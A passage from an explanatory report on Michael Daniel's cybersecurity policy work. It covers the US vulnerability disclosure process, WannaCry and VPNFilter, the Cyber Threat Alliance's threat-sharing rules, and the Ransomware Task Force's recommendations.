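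They proposed an executive order that would make the VEP compulsory, publish its criteria and name the final decision-maker. Agencies would have to disclose a flaw once it had served its purpose or the balance of interests had changed. An agency that bought a flaw would have to obtain exclusive rights to it, including the right to disclose it. The secretariat would move from the NSA to DHS, because the NSA was merging its defensive directorate with the one that collects intelligence. An annual public report would give the number of flaws found, disclosed and kept secret, and the average time before disclosure.

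They also wanted Congress to order independent audits and pay for more research into flaws. An agency that depends on a secret flaw usually needs another before it can give up the first. With enough money, they argued, agencies could keep finding replacements and disclose each flaw after a short period of use. The research funding is their most original proposal, though it would try to make software safer by having the government look for more ways to break into it.

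### The stolen tools and the 2017 charter

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking top-secret NSA hacking tools in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). One tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and in May 2017 helped spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked victims' data and demanded payment. NotPetya, which the US government later attributed to Russia, used the same flaw a month later and did even more damage. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reported that the US government had found the flaw many years earlier and kept it secret.

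Daniel's nine questions had covered the chance that someone else would discover a flaw, but not that someone would steal the government's knowledge of it. Theft can be worse, because the thief may also get a working tool. Disclosure would not have prevented all the harm, however. Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017, and WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed it. Daniel had noticed the same problem at OMB.

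War Room treats the decision to keep the Windows flaw secret as a result of the VEP. But if the NSA found the flaw before 2014, Daniel's account of those years suggests that the agency first reviewed it internally, without the departments that might have objected.

On 15 November 2017 the Trump White House published a new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It makes disclosure the rule unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, and it describes disclosure as right in the "vast majority" of cases, a stronger phrase than Daniel's. Joyce, Daniel's successor, still defended keeping some flaws secret for use against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise escape notice, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

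The charter put the NSC in charge of the process and made the criteria public, as Schwartz and Knake had wanted. But the NSA kept the secretariat, and flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements remained exempt. Congress later required annual reports to its intelligence committees, with an unclassified appendix for the public. According to Zero Day, these reporting requirements are the only part of the VEP in law, so a president can change the rest after notifying the committees.

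ODNI released the first public figures at the end of the Biden administration, in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new cases and 10 were flaws that the board had kept in earlier years. ODNI did not give the number patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect it, and it did not say how many flaws the board had reviewed or kept. The published figures are consistent with the old claim of a 90 per cent disclosure rate, which would mean that the board kept about three of that year's new cases, but also with a rate of 50 per cent, which would mean that it kept 29.

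In the 2026 article, Daniel and Healey argued that the government must change how it keeps vulnerabilities for offensive operations because so many flaws are being discovered with AI. Hendrix and Faler (2026) noted in *Bugmageddon?* that by 13 November 2026 the year's count of publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. A board that disclosed 39 flaws in a year would struggle to debate thousands one by one.

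Faster discovery also changes the answers to Daniel's 2014 questions. Other people are more likely to find any flaw the government keeps secret, which strengthens the case for disclosure. Agencies can also find replacements more easily, so they lose less by disclosing one. But disclosure protects people only once they install the patch, and many organisations are already behind on patching. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws that one AI model had found.

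## The Cyber Threat Alliance and the Ransomware Task Force, 2017 to 2026

In 2014 four competing security companies, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, began informally sharing threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and their technical traces. They called the group the Cyber Threat Alliance and tested the idea in a 90-day trial the next year. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) lists problems that remained after the trial, including how to measure each member's contribution and how to turn large amounts of data into working protection.

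The CTA became a nonprofit in January 2017 and named Daniel its president in February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cyber Threat Alliance Names Former White House Cybersecurity Head As President*. Cisco and Check Point joined as founding members. Governments may work with the CTA but cannot join it. Daniel explained in Palo Alto Networks' podcast *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025) that the founders did not want the CTA to appear to be doing a government's bidding. This was a real risk because its first president came straight from the White House.

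### Why competitors share

A security product can block an attack if it recognises an indicator of compromise, which is a trace such as the address of a criminal's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A security firm gathers these indicators mainly from its own customers, so it may know nothing about an attacker who has hit only a rival's customers. Daniel told Computerworld Australia that "nobody has a complete data pool", including the US government (*Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share*, 2017).

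Independent research supports him. Xander Bouwman and colleagues had full access to the paid data of two leading vendors and found that the vendors' data on the attackers they tracked overlapped by only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent, according to *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026).

Daniel argues that sharing threat data makes commercial sense because almost no security company makes its money from indicators. Customers pay for a product that works, good service and knowledge of their industry, and a company with more data can improve all of these. Its rivals improve too, but they then have to compete on what they do with the data. In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (2025), Daniel added that regular sharing makes analysts defend their conclusions to their peers and lets them get to know one another before a crisis.

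This argument applies better to firms that sell firewalls or antivirus software than to firms that sell intelligence. The *Case-Control* paper names eight companies that sell intelligence services, including CrowdStrike, Mandiant and Flashpoint, and none of them was on the CTA's membership list in November 2026. Some smaller intelligence sellers, such as Silent Push, have joined.

Competitors also worry about the law, so every CTA meeting opens with an antitrust statement that forbids members to discuss products, prices or future plans. The 2015 information-sharing law gives them further protection, and *CTA's Daniel argues for reauthorizing cyber threat sharing law* (Friedman, 2025) reported Daniel's case for renewing it before it expired that September. Daniel considers the everyday obstacles more cultural than technical. He said on the podcast that sharing is usually somebody's fifth or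 sixth priority and that it happens when an executive insists on it.

### The duty to contribute

Each firm would gain most by taking the others' indicators and sharing none, but if many firms did that, there would soon be few indicators to take. The CTA therefore requires members to contribute and does not accept money instead, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone*.

An algorithm scores what members send in. In 2017, Daniel said, an indicator new to the CTA earned 5 points, and each piece of context about it, such as the group behind the malware or the industry it targeted, earned 10. Members had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. A firm that sent only bare indicators would have needed 2,000 new ones daily, while one that added three pieces of context to each would have earned 35 points per indicator and needed only 286.

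Members who meet the threshold can use all the shared data. Each keeps its own copy of the database and builds the data into its own products. In 2017, these copies updated every five minutes by default. Nobody can contribute anonymously, so bad data can be traced to the firm that sent it.

Daniel expected the algorithm to change as members learned what was useful. In *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, Brown (2026) wrote that his company, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week. Under the 2017 rules, a member sharing only bare indicators would have needed 14,000, so either the threshold has changed or Trinity earns much of its score from context.

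A points system can still reward information of little use. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) compared antivirus vendors by the volume and quality of their indicators, with quality including correctness and relevance. Several vendors with very high volumes scored close to zero on quality. The CTA's bonus for context and its regular reviews of data quality make it harder to earn points with large amounts of poor data. But Neil Jenkins, then the CTA's chief analytic officer, acknowledged in *Threat Intelligence Sharing in Practice* (2022) that members' automated systems often do not use the context they receive. A firm could therefore earn most of its points with information that other members' products do not use.

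Members also withhold some data. Some customers do not allow a security firm to share malware found on their networks, and some firms share an indicator only after seeing it at several customers, so that nobody can identify the victim. Jenkins concluded that no member shares everything it has and that the CTA does not expect it to.

### Sharing research before publication

Members also show one another research reports, usually 24 to 72 hours before publishing them, according to Jenkins in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*. Recipients use the time to update their products and must keep the report secret until it comes out. Michael Sikorski of Palo Alto Networks, who sits on the CTA's board, said on the 2025 podcast that other attackers start copying a published technique within 48 to 72 hours. A firm that first learns of the technique from the publication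 has to build its defences in that time.

The best-documented case is VPNFilter, malicious software that infected more than 500,000 routers and other network devices in at least 54 countries. Cisco Talos (2019), Cisco's threat research team, described the investigation. In August 2017 the FBI learned of a home router that kept trying to download an image from the photo-sharing site Photobucket. The attackers had hidden the address of their control server in the image's metadata and had set up their own website as a backup. In March 2018 more samples turned up with a coding mistake also found in software used against Ukraine's power grid. Government agencies linked the samples to APT28, a hacking group in Russian intelligence.

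VPNFilter could steal passwords, watch industrial control traffic or disable the devices permanently. On 8 and 17 May 2018 infections jumped, almost entirely in Ukraine, and Talos concluded that an attack was close. Publishing at once would have alerted the attackers while most security products still could not detect their software. Talos instead worked with the FBI, which targeted the botnet's control system, and briefed the other CTA members so that they could prepare their products. It published on 23 May. McAfee's *VPNFilter Botnet Targets Networking Devices* confirms that Talos notified the members, and the Internet Society's *To Tackle the VPNFilter Botnet* reports that it did so before going public.

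The FBI probably did the most to stop the attack, because it seized the attackers' control system and they could no longer send commands to the infected devices. The CTA's members helped customers detect and block the software, but Talos did not say how many devices this protected. It also acknowledged that nobody will ever know exactly what the attackers had planned.

The episode encouraged more early sharing. CyberScoop's *Researchers are still using lessons from VPNFilter to track threats* (2019) reported that the CTA had since warned of several other threats. Jenkins counted more than 215 reports and blog posts shared early since May 2018.

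Members have also agreed on how to write about flaws in one another's products. A researcher may publish an article on how attackers use a flaw in a competitor's firewall, but must tell the competitor first and avoid sensationalism. The competitor cannot veto the article. Daniel reasons that every company's products have flaws, so a firm that mocks a rival may later be in the same position.

### Growth and evidence of results

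The CTA had 12 members in 2017, by Daniel's count. In June 2018, the Senate Intelligence Committee noted that its members included nine of the world's largest cybersecurity firms. The CTA had 32 members by February 2021 and 39 in November 2026, when it announced that the security company Seceon had joined (Jarvis, 2026, *Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member*). Daniel was still its president and chief executive. Growth has slowed since 2021, and the members do not include Microsoft, Google or CrowdStrike, which see a large share of the world's attacks.

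Most of the evidence that the sharing works comes from the CTA and its members. Jenkins reported nearly 300 million shared indicators between February 2017 and September 2022, but some of those may never have stopped an attack. Daniel's favourite example is WannaCry, which everyone at first assumed spread by email. The CTA got its members' analysts on a call, and none of them had seen an infected message, so they started looking for another route. The story is plausible, because the stolen Windows exploit let WannaCry spread without email. No single firm could have been confident from its own customers alone that email wasn't the route.

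The nearest independent test concerns a different group, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had more than 4,000 volunteers. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that the coalition mostly collected what the security industry already knew. Existing detection systems had identified 58.4 per cent of the internet domains on its blocklist by the time it added them. The figure was only 25.1 per cent for domains related to COVID-19, so the volunteers found many of these that others had missed, but they made up less than 4 per cent of the list.

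The CTA should do better than the coalition in one respect, because its members contribute data from their own customers. But nobody has published a comparable study of the CTA. There is good evidence that security firms see different attacks and that early warnings reach members, but there is no good evidence of how many attacks the sharing has prevented.

### The Ransomware Task Force

In early 2021 the Institute for Security and Technology, a San Francisco Bay Area nonprofit, brought together more than 60 experts in the Ransomware Task Force to plan a response to ransomware, extortion software that locks victims' data, such as WannaCry. Daniel was one of eight co-chairs of its working groups. John Davis of Palo Alto Networks, Megan Stifel of the Global Cyber Alliance and Michael Phillips of the insurance firm Resilience co-chaired the task force as a whole.

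The Ransomware Task Force worked for three months and published its report, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Combating Ransomware* (2021), on 29 April 2021. The report makes 48 recommendations under four goals.

| Goal | Recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deter attacks | 12 | Form an international coalition; put pressure on countries that shelter criminals |
| Disrupt the business and cut its profits | 12 | Make cryptocurrency exchanges obey existing money-laundering laws; draw up target lists of criminals |
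| Help organisations prepare | 13 | Write a clear guide to defence; require basic security from local governments |
| Respond better | 11 | Set up a fund for victims; require victims to report a payment before making it |

The members could not agree on whether governments should ban ransom payments. Supporters of a ban argued that criminals attack for money and will move on if nobody can pay, and that ransoms finance other crimes. Opponents expected criminals to test the ban first by attacking the hospitals and local governments least able to hold out. They also expected some victims to pay secretly, which would give the criminals something else to blackmail them with, and said attackers might move to countries without a ban.

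The task force agreed only that governments should discourage payment as far as possible. It advised any government that did want a ban to announce it well in advance, phase it in, perhaps starting with public bodies, and support victims who refuse to pay. The British government took a similar approach in July 2025, when it announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Daniel's position in the 2021 debate is not on record. It can't be inferred from his role as a co-chair, because the report states that its recommendations do not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

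The task force expected attacks to decline within a year if governments and companies carried out the whole plan. A year later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Ransomware Task Force* (2022) noted much action but also a continued rise in observed incidents. Much of the plan was still unfinished, so the rise does not refute the forecast. By May 2023 the institute counted some action on 92 per cent of the recommendations and significant progress on half. More than 30 countries had formed an anti-ransomware coalition, and Congress had passed a law that would require critical infrastructure companies to report ransom payments within 24 hours, once the government wrote the detailed rules.

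The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Ransomware Task Force* (2024) also lists more recent steps, including a new version of the NIST framework and a US–European project to compare rules on reporting incidents. These steps may help, but they are guidance and preparation, and do not show that criminals are earning less.

The task force's 2021 report put ransom payments in 2020 at nearly $350 million, using figures from Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. Chainalysis later raised its 2020 estimate as it identified more criminal accounts. By its count, payments peaked at about $1.25 billion in 2023 and fell to about $814 million in 2024, when police disrupted the large LockBit group and more victims refused to pay. The 2024 total was still above the figure that had alarmed the task force.

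### Daniel's policy proposals

Daniel's proposals are based on the view he formed at OMB that weak security is largely a problem of incentives. He favours moving more of the burden of security from ordinary users to the companies best able to carry it, and making software companies liable for insecure products. In *Homeland Cybersecurity*, his testimony to a House committee, Daniel (2021) asked the government to push each industry to set a "standard of care", a generally accepted level of security. Companies would then know how much to invest and what a court might expect of them. However, an industry that writes its own standard has reason to set it low.

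He also wants companies to disclose more about their security so that customers and investors can put pressure on them, but he thinks the Securities and Exchange Commission demands disclosure too soon. Its rule gives listed companies four days to report a serious incident. Daniel said on the 2025 podcast that companies know too little by then, and that they would do better to disclose incidents in their quarterly and annual reports. The four days begin only when the company decides that the incident is material to investors, which weakens his objection.

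The proposal closest to Daniel's work at the CTA is "operational collaboration", in which companies and governments share information and coordinate the timing of their actions against attackers. In the VPNFilter case, for example, the FBI seized the control system while security firms updated their products. In his testimony, Daniel called for far more such operations, faster and on a larger scale, using sanctions, diplomacy and arrests as well as technical means. The task force likewise recommended a sustained campaign against ransomware groups. Criminals can rebuild after one seizure, but repeated disruption makes them spend more time and money.

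Daniel sees federal fairness rules as an obstacle because officials who work with one company often feel obliged to invite all of them, and large groups struggle to act quickly. He would let agencies choose the few firms whose technology or view of an attack matters most. This would probably make operations faster, but it would also give large security companies, including some CTA members, privileged access to the government.

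He also supports the Cybercrime Atlas, a World Economic Forum project launched in 2023. Its researchers, many of them from security companies, use public information to map criminal groups and the services they depend on, and pass their findings to police. This map could help investigators choose targets for a long campaign.

But Daniel opposes "hacking back", in which a company breaks into its attacker's computers. He testified that the government can penalize attackers in ways the private sector "cannot and should not", and gave arrests and sanctions as examples. He accepts other private action, such as Microsoft's lawsuits against attackers. A company that hacked back against devices infected with VPNFilter might have damaged routers belonging to innocent households.

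The US government has since moved towards giving companies a larger role. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* that Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, believed all Americans would benefit from letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime.

### Views on AI

In a late 2024 talk, Daniel said that attackers were adopting AI more slowly than expected. That assessment is now out of date. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) described an espionage campaign in which AI had carried out much of the attack autonomously. Anthropic, which disclosed the campaign, had also used AI to detect and stop it. In his September 2026 article on the CTA's website, Brown cited an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers already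 use AI to study targets, deceive people and write malware.

Daniel has published little on the subject since the talk, mainly a 2026 article with Healey on software flaws the government keeps secret. Within the CTA, faster attackers would affect early sharing most. If attackers can copy a published technique in hours instead of two or three days, advance notice becomes more valuable to members, and defenders who first read about the technique on publication day have less time to catch up.
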